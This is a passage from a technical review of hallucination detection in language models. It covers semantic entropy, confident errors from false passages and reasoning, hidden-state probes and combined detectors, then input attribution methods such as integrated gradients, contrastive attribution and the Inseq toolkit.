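Semantic entropy estimates H(meaning), the uncertainty over what an answer means, and leaves out uncertainty over how it is worded. It doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so it misses a misconception that the model repeats in every sample.

Pretraining can make a wrong answer highly probable. The penalty for each token is its negative log-probability, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of continuations in the training text. The model will therefore assign high probability to a misconception that most texts repeat, or to a wrong answer that follows naturally from a false statement in the prompt.

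A model can make a confident error on a question that it can also answer correctly. Kim and colleagues compare some errors to the way many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. When Kim and colleagues asked models each question in 30 different wordings, some of the wrong answers became correct under at least one wording. For these questions, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

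Kim and colleagues expect this problem to grow because, as developers teach models to admit uncertainty, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones. These are the hardest errors to catch with detectors based on output probabilities.

### False passages produce confident errors

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared models' answers to the same question when the accompanying passage varied. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times in each of three conditions: no passage, the true passage and the false passage. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the answers.

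The share of correct answers to a question was most often close to 1 when the passage was true and close to 0 when it was false. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. With the false passage, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, even though the passage conflicted with what they had learned in training. The effect was strongest in the Gemma model.

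Their measure of uncertainty uses raw logits instead of probabilities. For the K largest logits a_k at a position, it is

K / Σ_k (a_k + 1)

so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. In one example, they asked a Qwen model who the US president was. With no context, the top logit was 30.62, for "Joe". When the prompt stated that one "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the top logit was 45.28, for "Ol", the beginning of "Oliver". Applied to the five logits shown for each case, the formula gives 0.045 without context and 0.033 with the false statement.

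One weakness of this measure is that it depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to each of the five logits in the no-context case would lower the score to 0.031 without changing any probability. Part of the drop under false passages may therefore reflect a shift in level instead of greater confidence. The 15 sampled answers provide separate evidence. The right answer seldom appeared among them after a false passage, so a user who drew more answers would rarely have seen it.

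In errors of this kind, the model's answer is false because it faithfully follows a false source. The model's low uncertainty correctly indicated that the passage settled the question. Uncertainty also fell when a true passage corrected a wrong answer. Entropy may therefore help to detect a failed search, as the earlier test on a financial report suggested, but it does not help to detect false information in the document retrieved.

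### Reasoning removes errors and hides some of the rest

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the answer token's probabilities in multiple-choice tests. The table compares direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, using AUROCs calculated from those probabilities.

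| Model and test | Accuracy | Change in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% to 97.7% | −72% | 0.860 to 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% to 91.6% | −54% | 0.800 to 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% to 87.9% | −93% | 0.782 to 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, MMLU | 54.6% to 77.4% | −87% | 0.718 to 0.642 |

Entropy probably drops because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Once the reasoning concludes that the answer is B, the token "B" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Any uncertainty arose earlier, where the reasoning went wrong, so a score computed on the answer token misses it. In the distilled DeepSeek model, wrong answers given after reasoning had probabilities about as high as answers in general.

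A second possible cause is that reasoning corrects the easier errors, which would make those that remain harder to detect even if nothing else changed. The experiment does not separate these effects.

The loss in AUROC is also small compared with the gain in accuracy. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the Llama model made about 111 errors without reasoning and 27 with it. A detector would have to catch about three quarters of the errors in the direct answers to leave as few undetected as reasoning does without a detector.

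The evidence for longer answers is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and colleagues combined three styles of reasoning prompt with four datasets, four models, two ways of labeling answers and eight detectors. Reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), counting drops of any size. The labeling method made a large difference. When correctness depended on matching the reference text, reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity in 41 of 48 cases. When it depended on similarity of meaning, reasoning did so in 23 of 48, about what chance would give. Text matching may mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong, and reasoning prompts tend to produce wordy answers.

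Detectors that compare several sampled answers were somewhat less affected. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers differ. Its AUROC fell in 48 of 96 cases, compared with 64 for perplexity. In one example, a model with a reasoning prompt gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, but the right one, "The Kentuckian", still appeared in 3 of 15 samples.

### Strong associations look like knowledge

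A model can also be confident because a question contains a misleading clue. To study this in a controlled setting, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. To link surnames to attributes, they gave each person the attribute assigned to their surname with an adjustable probability ρ, and otherwise drew it at random. They trained small language models on texts describing half of these people and kept the other half for testing.

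A small calculation shows why a detector should fail here. Suppose there are ten possible cities and ρ is 0.9. Then a person's city matches the one linked to their surname with probability 0.91, and each of the other nine cities has probability 0.01. A well-calibrated model asked about an unfamiliar person should give these probabilities, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, compared with 2.30 if surnames carried no information. Its top answer will be right 91% of the time. But that answer gets the same probability whether it is right or wrong, because the surname is the only evidence available, so no threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers.

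The results supported this reasoning. The detectors tested were perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and a linear probe on the hidden states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. Under strong correlations, the models gave that answer less often, and increasing their size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help.

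A theorem shows how a detector can miss confident errors in a simpler kind of learner. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. In the "correlation" regions, 99% of labels have the same sign, so the best prediction has a size of 0.98. In a "noisy" region, both labels are equally likely and the best prediction is 0. The detector flags any prediction f(x) for which |f(x)| is below a threshold. As the training data grow, the predictions of a learner that generalizes well approach a size of 0.98 everywhere in the correlation regions, including at new points. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore misses the errors on the 1% of inputs whose labels have the opposite sign. Errors would be easy to detect in a learner that only memorized its examples, but that learner could not answer anything new. The proof covers kernel regression, a classical method of fitting curves, and extends to very wide neural networks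 only through an approximation, so it is only an analogy for language models.

Nobody can set ρ for real models, so Wang and colleagues instead measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5 and three other models gave more consistent answers and reported more confidence when this overlap was high. For the two open models on which the researchers could run all the detectors, the detectors performed worse as overlap rose and were barely better than guessing in the top fifth. This evidence is less direct because overlap measures all strong associations, including true ones such as the link between Canberra and Australia.

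Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, traced such associations to individual words. In one question, the model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picked him. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data, and that this link outweighed the explicit exclusion.

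To test whether frequency can have this effect, they continued training three models on invented pairs of people and varied how often one shared fact appeared with each person. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models preferred the person who appeared with the fact more often. From equal to the most uneven exposure, the preference score rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2.

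Strong influence from a single word is not by itself a sign of error. When Tong and colleagues neutralized a keyword by replacing its embedding with an average one, the balance between the two candidate answers shifted by an average of 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The direction of the shift was more useful than its size, because neutralizing a misleading word often moved support to the other candidate, while neutralizing a helpful word tended to leave neither candidate clearly favored. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the model had the necessary facts. It needs two candidate answers to compare, which are rarely available in ordinary use.

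### Finding the wrong detail in a long text

A biography or a medical answer contains dozens of facts, and a reader needs to know which are wrong. Yeh and colleagues divided 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units that they call entities, including neutral words such as "he" and "on". About 15% of the entities were hallucinated. They computed token scores with 17 other models, so every score here comes from an observer model.

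*HalluEntity* reports an AUROC of 0.57 for both negative log-probability and token entropy with Llama 3 8B as the observer. At its best threshold, negative log-probability flagged 74% of the hallucinated units, but only 18% of the units it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 15% if every unit had been flagged. Larger observers rarely did much better.

Token-level uncertainty signals miss some errors because of where those errors fall in a sentence. Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. But negative log-probability is high at the start, where many continuations are possible, and lower near the end, where the earlier words have narrowed the options. A detector that relies on it therefore flags correct words at the start and misses wrong dates and places at the end.

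Focus, the best method in the comparison, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords such as names, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds to each token's score part of the scores of the earlier tokens it attends to most. The keyword filter helps because function words are almost never wrong, but it doesn't help distinguish correct names from incorrect ones, and Focus produced many false alarms on correct names. When fewer than 10% of a biography's units were wrong, every method had an F1 score of only about 0.2.

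Scores from the generating model itself do better, though they still miss much. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Llama models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and similar details that it could not confirm. The researchers trained probes on these labels. The linear probe takes the hidden state h of each token from a layer near the top of the model and computes

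p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A detail's score is the highest p among its tokens. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own weights.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact and HealthBench require long answers. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

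| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10% on LongFact, token entropy found 30% of the fabricated details, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%. Results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were similar on long answers but not on short ones. On TriviaQA, its token entropy scored 0.938, higher than the linear probe's 0.918. Entropy can thus be an excellent signal when the answer is a single name, but it is much less useful when the name is one of many details in a long text.

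Labeling errors limit the precision of these figures. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes are also designed to detect incorrect details, so they may miss a false relation between real people or places. The researchers tested the probes in practice by having a model stop and decline to answer a SimpleQA question whenever a probe's score became too high. About half of the correct answers were lost when hallucinations were reduced by a useful amount.

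### What the probes' lead implies

A model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain all the information that shapes those probabilities and may contain more. Probes trained on the hidden states detect errors better than entropy or perplexity does, which implies that the hidden states hold information about errors that the output probabilities don't show, or at least not in a form those measures pick up.

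Part of the probes' lead over entropy and perplexity comes from training on thousands of labeled examples, which the other two methods did not use. A probe may learn that exact dates and legal citations are often wrong, which a classifier could also learn from the text alone. Probes also worked well on text written by other models, which is consistent with this explanation.

Zhou and colleagues compared the average log-probability of an answer with a probe on averaged hidden states, using the same three models as in their experiment with passages. On TriviaQA the two methods performed about equally, with mean AUROCs of 0.785 for log-probability and 0.790 for the probe. On TruthfulQA, where confident errors are more likely because the questions invite common misconceptions, log-probability fell to 0.578 and the probe only to 0.743. The comparison did not include the false passages, so it does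 not show whether a probe would catch the errors they cause.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting errors by how models responded to rewording. Signals from hidden states were most useful for answers that stayed wrong under every wording, while comparisons of meaning were most useful for answers that some rewording corrected. Hidden-state signals have limits too, since the linear probe failed along with every other method in the surname experiment. If a model has no information that distinguishes a stranger from the typical bearer of a surname, a probe can't find any in its activations.

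### Combining token scores with semantic entropy

Token scores and semantic entropy fail on partly different errors, so a detector might gain from using both. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Tokens to Semantics* on seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4, with ten sampled answers per question in most tests. Semantic entropy is zero when all the sampled answers are grouped as having the same meaning. The share of hallucinated cases where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

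Token scores helped detect hallucinations in some of these cases. The researchers' own score, TopK, adds the mean token entropy of the sampled answers to the variance of their average log-probabilities. In cases with a single group, between 21% and 56% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for non-hallucinated ones. A useless score would put 50% there, so TopK was quite informative on some datasets and useless on others.

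Some of semantic entropy's failures came from how answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, but two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so the grouping discarded differences between the samples. A variant that uses the exact degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.750 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.492.

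Disagreement between answers can also be harmless. One AmbigQA question is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Varying among these answers raises semantic entropy even though all of them are correct.

The combined detector, Stacked, is a logistic regression trained on features of both kinds. Its three versions use different measures of semantic uncertainty. Together, they led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and the best of the three was within 0.05 of the top AUROC in 20. Choosing the best of three after the fact somewhat overstates the method's performance. On GPT-5.4, each version averaged between 0.67 and 0.68 over the seven datasets, while TopK averaged 0.69 without any training. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate token per position for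 that model, so TopK ran without its entropy term.

On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with another method's, so the gain from combining the signals is modest and uncertain. Both signals miss errors that a model repeats with high token probability.

### How the families of detectors rank

Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors under a shared protocol, so the families can be ranked directly. The table shows AUROCs for six of the detectors, averaged over two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

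| Detector | What it reads | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | sampled texts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | sampled texts and probabilities | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| CCS | hidden states | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
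| MIND | hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The best detectors in the table use hidden states, but so does the worst one for question answering. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Li and colleagues describe MIND's training as unsupervised, so correctness labels are unlikely to explain the whole advantage of hidden states. CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives consistent results for contrasting statements, often performed close to chance. These differences largely cancel out in the average for detectors that use the model's internals. On Llama 3.2 3B, that average was 0.659, compared with 0.665 for detectors that use probabilities and 0.661 for those that use only text.

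Perplexity, which needs one answer and no training, outscored semantic entropy in four of the five columns. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used in their main experiments, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. On question answering, methods that reused a single answer came close to those that generated several, while on reasoning and code, generating several answers was more often worth the extra computation.

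A method that does well with one model may do much worse with another. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as SAPLMA. With Qwen3 8B, the probe scored 0.65, while SAPLMA still scored 0.81.

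## What does input attribution measure in a text generator?

Input attribution estimates how much each input token influenced the model's choice of an output token. Token probabilities and hidden states describe the model's state when it picks a token, but they don't show which words of the prompt led to the choice. Attribution gives a score to each pair of input and output tokens, so a 13-token prompt and a 12-token answer produce a table of at least 156 scores.

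*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines attribution by influence alone, which is different from support. In the earlier "Oliver Trump" example, a good attribution method should give the prompt's false statement a high score because that statement caused the answer.

### Estimating the effect of removing a token

The direct way to measure a token's influence is to remove it and run the model again. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking all attention to the token, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. This method needs one extra run for every input token, while gradients give an estimate for all tokens from a single backward pass.

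Let x_i be the embedding of input token i, X the whole list of embeddings, and f(X) the score under study, such as the logit of the output token. Let g_i be the gradient of f with respect to x_i. If each embedding changes by a small amount Δ_i, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(X + Δ) ≈ f(X) + Σ_i g_i · Δ_i

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Replacing one token's embedding with zeros is a crude way to imitate its removal. In that case Δ_i = −x_i, the other changes are zero, and rearranging gives

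f(X) − f(X with x_i = 0) ≈ g_i · x_i

The right-hand side is called the input-times-gradient attribution. It is positive if the token raises the score and negative if it lowers it. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) applies the same kind of product to a model's internal components and notes that multiplying a component's output by 1 + δ should change the score by about δ times the component's attribution. Likewise, lengthening the embedding x_i by 10% should change the score by about a tenth of the token's attribution.

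Suppose a toy model reads only the tokens "capital", "of" and "Australia", and its logit for "Sydney" is 2. The table uses made-up embeddings of two numbers each.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient of the "Sydney" logit | Gradient norm | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| of | (1, 1) | (0.6, −0.5) | 1.1 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Australia | (2, 1) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.9 | 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 |

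The gradient norm, an older and simpler method, measures only how steep the slopes are. Here it is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, the version Ye and colleagues use. It ranks "of" first because small changes to that embedding could move the logit a lot. Input-times-gradient instead estimates how much the current embedding contributes to the logit. It ranks "of" last because one of the embedding's two numbers raises the logit and the other lowers it by almost as much.

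### Flat regions and integrated gradients

The three attributions add up to exactly 2, the logit of "Sydney", because the toy model is linear and has no constant term. In a real network, unlike in the toy model, the slopes vary with the input, so an estimate based on the slope at one point can be badly wrong.

Suppose a prompt has a single token whose embedding is one number, x, and the output's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The probability is 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.5 at x = 0, so changing the embedding from 0 to 5 adds 0.493. But the curve is almost flat at x = 5, with a slope of 0.0066, so input-times-gradient, which multiplies the slope by x, attributes only 0.033 to the token. Researchers call this problem saturation.

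Integrated gradients address it by averaging the slopes along a straight path from an uninformative baseline X′ to the real input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(X′ + α(X − X′)) dα

A program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. In the example, with a baseline of zero, five steps give 0.371 and fifty give 0.481. With more steps, the result approaches the true difference of 0.493, because the attributions of all tokens add up to f(X) − f(X′). This is called the completeness property.

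This method requires more computation, and its scores depend on the baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, estimates that it takes roughly 50 to 300 forward passes and warns that changing the baseline can change the scores dramatically. Zero embeddings are a common baseline, but *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) uses an empty padded sentence. Most points along the path from the baseline to the input do not correspond to real text.

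Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch abruptly along the path, and these jumps change the output without appearing in the gradient. With 200 steps, the attributions failed to account for a median of 47% of the change in score across 60 questions. When Nguyen kept the choice of subnetworks fixed, the gap fell to 17%.

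### Why this token and not that one

A word may raise the logits of many candidates at once. In the toy model, suppose the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" have the same gradients for "of" and "Australia", but the "Canberra" logit has a gradient of (0.5, 0.4) for "capital". The table shows input-times-gradient for each city's logit and for the difference between the two.

| Token | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Sydney" minus "Canberra" |
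|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| of | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

If the program drew "Sydney", ordinary attribution would correctly identify "Australia" as the main influence. But this doesn't help explain the error, because "Australia" favors the right answer just as strongly. The last column gives contrastive attribution, which measures influence on the choice between two tokens. There, "capital" counts against "Sydney", so the error would contradict the prompt's only relevant clue.

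Contrastive attribution can also separate meaning from grammar. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, give the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", where "barking" and "crying" are both grammatical. Attributing the difference between their probabilities highlights the role of "dog" in the choice of "barking". But the technique needs an alternative token. In the controlled experiments by Ye and colleagues, the alternative is the answer a competing rule would give, but a detector checking an unknown fact doesn't have the right answer to compare against. It could use the model's second choice, but that may be just another wording of the first.

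### The target changes the result

The score f can be the output token's raw logit, log-probability or probability, and each has a different gradient.

Let c be the chosen token, z its logit, p its probability and S the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that p = exp(z) / S. Differentiating with respect to z gives

dp/dz = exp(z)/S − exp(z)²/S² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The derivative of log p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) divided by p, which is 1 − p. The derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. The table gives the values for the earlier examples of a close contest and a confident error, and for a token to which the model gives a very low probability.

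| Probability of the token | Logit as target | Log-probability as target | Probability as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.250 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both derivatives of the probability scores approach zero as p approaches 1. The other candidates' logits also depend on the input, but taking them into account leaves the factor in place:

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × (gradient of z − average gradient of the other logits)

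The attribution of a token's log-probability equals 1 − p times its contrastive attribution against the average of the other candidates, where p is the token's probability and the average weights each candidate by its own probability. The attribution of the probability itself has a further factor of p.

If the bracket stays the same, log-probability attributions are 17 times larger in the close contest than in the confident error. The size of an attribution thus partly repeats the information in the token's probability, so a detector that uses it can seem to add a new signal when it is mostly measuring uncertainty again. An experiment has to compare attribution with token probability, or combine the two, to show that attribution adds something. Attributions also become small for confident errors, which are the errors that token probabilities miss.

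Attributing the raw logit avoids this factor but includes influences that all candidates share. With only "Canberra" and "Sydney" as candidates, the toy model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.269. "Australia" has the largest attribution for the "Sydney" logit, at 1.6, but for the log-probability of "Sydney" it gets zero and "capital" gets −0.73.

Nguyen measured how much the choice of target changes the ranking of prompt tokens, using integrated gradients on OLMoE's answers to 120 questions. The rank correlation between the tokens' scores was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability targets, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

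Whether the ranking of input tokens changes when the target is an output token's probability p instead of log p depends on the attribution method. For a single output token, the gradient of p equals the gradient of log p multiplied by p. Input-times-gradient takes the gradient at one point, so p scales every input token's score equally and both targets give the same ranking. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path on which p changes, so the two targets weight parts of the path differently and can rank the input tokens differently.

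### Forced decoding and the Inseq toolkit

A researcher often needs attributions for a text that already exists, such as an answer that annotators have marked for errors. Letting the model generate again might produce a different answer. Forced decoding solves this by running the model over the fixed text. Inseq, an open-source Python library that Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, introduced, combines forced decoding with attribution as follows:

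1. The user loads a model and an attribution method, such as input-times-gradient, then supplies a prompt and an output text. Inseq skips the generation step.
2. The model processes the prompt and computes probabilities for the first output token. Inseq takes the score of the token that appears in the supplied text, even if another token is more probable.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of this score with respect to each input embedding, and the method turns the gradients into attributions.
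4. Inseq adds the supplied token to the input and repeats the calculation for the next one. It can also record the probability or entropy at each position.

Sarti and colleagues call this constrained attribution because the supplied text constrains the decoding. The constraint applies only to the output. Which input tokens may receive credit is a separate choice.

One example in Inseq's instructions gives GPT-2 the prompt "The manager went home because" and forces the continuation "he was sick", regardless of what the model would have generated. The toolkit then computes input-times-gradient for the difference between the probabilities of this continuation and the alternative, "she was sick", so the scores show which words favored "he" over "she".

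The supplied text may also come from another model. *Usable XAI* (2024), for instance, used the open model Vicuna-7B to compute attributions for ChatGPT's answers. But Sarti and colleagues warn that constrained decoding has limitations when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write itself. The choice of target matters here too, because if a supplied token has a probability of 0.001, attributions of its probability will be tiny, while those of its log-probability will not.

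Inseq's defaults affect the results in two more ways. According to Inseq's documentation, the default target is the probability, and gradient methods return one value for each number in an embedding. The toolkit combines these values into one score per token by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Input-times-gradient as derived above adds them instead, so positive and negative values can cancel. For the output "Sydney" in the toy model, the default would give "of" a score of 0.78 and "capital" only 0.22, which reverses their order. The default also removes the sign, so a word that counted against the output looks the same as one that supported it.

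The toolkit then rescales the scores for each output token to add up to 1. This makes it easier to compare the relative influence of the input tokens, but discards the scores' overall size, including the factors of p and 1 − p. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) proposes that scores spread widely over the input are a sign of hallucination.

### When the model's own words get the credit

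A classifier has separate inputs and outputs, but in a text generator every output token becomes an input for the next one. The earlier part of the answer may therefore receive most of the attribution. Sarti and colleagues (2024) show this with the prompt "To innovate one should", which a model continued with "think outside the box". "Innovate" strongly influenced "think", which had a probability of 0.5. Later words depended increasingly on the earlier words of the idiom, and "box" had a probability of 0.99.

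The credited words can also include the model's own mistakes. In an example from the 2023 paper, a translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with the pronoun "zijn" ("his"). For this pronoun, "teacher" received an attribution of 0.03. The Dutch word "leraar" (a male teacher), which the model had already written, received 0.13, and the verb after it received 0.18. But "teacher" also affected the pronoun indirectly, because it influenced "leraar" more than any other English word did.

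Nguyen argues that attributions have no definite meaning until the researcher has specified what they are supposed to explain. He calls such a specification an attribution contract. It names the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which tokens are eligible to receive credit. Three contracts are relevant to ordinary text generators:

- **Local next-token:** the prompt and the earlier output can both receive credit for one output token.
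- **Prompt-conditioned:** only the prompt can receive credit for one output token, and the earlier output stays fixed.
- **Span-level:** only the prompt can receive credit, and the score is the log-probability of a whole stretch of output.

For example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Under the local contract, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, most of the credit goes to "black".

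In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE, 29% of the absolute attribution under the local contract went to the earlier output, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains general instructions. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the beginning-of-text token, which carries no content. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the shares may be quite different in long texts.

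When a model invents a fact while summarizing a document, a local attribution may assign most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. Concluding from this that the document played no part is a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. "Self" refers to credit for the summarizing model's own earlier words, even if a different model computes the scores. Finding out which part of the document contributed to the invented fact requires a contract under which only the document can receive credit.

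Excluding the earlier output can also change how the prompt tokens rank by score. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the local and prompt-conditioned scores was 0.63, and the two lists of top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. The rankings differ because fixing the earlier output changes the path along which the method averages the slopes. Input-times-gradient doesn't use a path, so for one output token, excluding the earlier output removes the scores of those earlier tokens but leaves the ranking of the prompt tokens unchanged. If the researcher then rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1, the prompt tokens' shares will still change, and so will any measure of how widely the shares are spread.

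For decoder-only models, which most chatbots use, Inseq attributes the output to all the text before it, which corresponds to the local contract. To study whether an answer depended on a source document, researchers must separate the document's attribution scores from those of the other text.

### Testing attributions by removing tokens

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used. A preliminary check is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. If the attributions stay the same, they can't reflect anything the model has learned. According to the Bau Lab notes, plain gradients and integrated gradients pass this check, while two other methods fail.

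The usual test removes tokens in order of attribution and measures the change in the output. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve it (sufficiency). Nguyen adds that the test must match the contract, so it must remove only eligible tokens, leave the others in place, and recompute the original output's score instead of generating a new answer. For OLMoE, integrated gradients gave a better removal order than chance for 91% of output tokens, even though its scores badly failed completeness, meaning they did not add up correctly.

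Removal creates a problem of its own, since text with missing words is unlike anything the model saw in training. Newer tests therefore use the scores as probabilities. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and a 20% chance of having it replaced with zeros. If D is the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after this change, and D₀ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero, then

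soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

The comprehensiveness version keeps each token with a probability of one minus its score, and divides the resulting distance by D₀.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these tests favor methods with high average scores, because such methods keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than the 0.086 for input-times-gradient, a real attribution method that kept 19 words.

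Their correction raises every score to a power chosen so that the average score equals a fixed value π. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36. Each method then keeps the same expected share of the tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

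The Grad-ELLM paper compares its own method, Grad-ELLM, with eight existing ones, including random scores, on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion. Grad-ELLM combines the gradient of the output logit at each attention layer with a measure of how closely each token matches the layer's query. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. No method was clearly best at sufficiency, but input-times-gradient was the only one in the top three for both models. It averaged 0.504 on one model and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores.

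Its comprehensiveness was better than that of random scores on one model (0.878 to 0.779) but marginally worse on the other (0.493 to 0.499). In the curves that Huang and Chan examined, methods had an advantage over random scores only when π was above about 0.5. The methods may rank the most important tokens in the wrong order, or the model may need more context than a few important words can provide. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Ranking errors would be a serious weakness for a detector that depends on the few highest-scoring tokens.

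Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, focus on saturation. They argue that curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, can help to reveal influence that the slope misses. Their method, HETA, computes

attribution = flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

Flow estimates how much information travels from the input token to the output through the attention layers. The masking effect is the change in the output probabilities when the input token is hidden.

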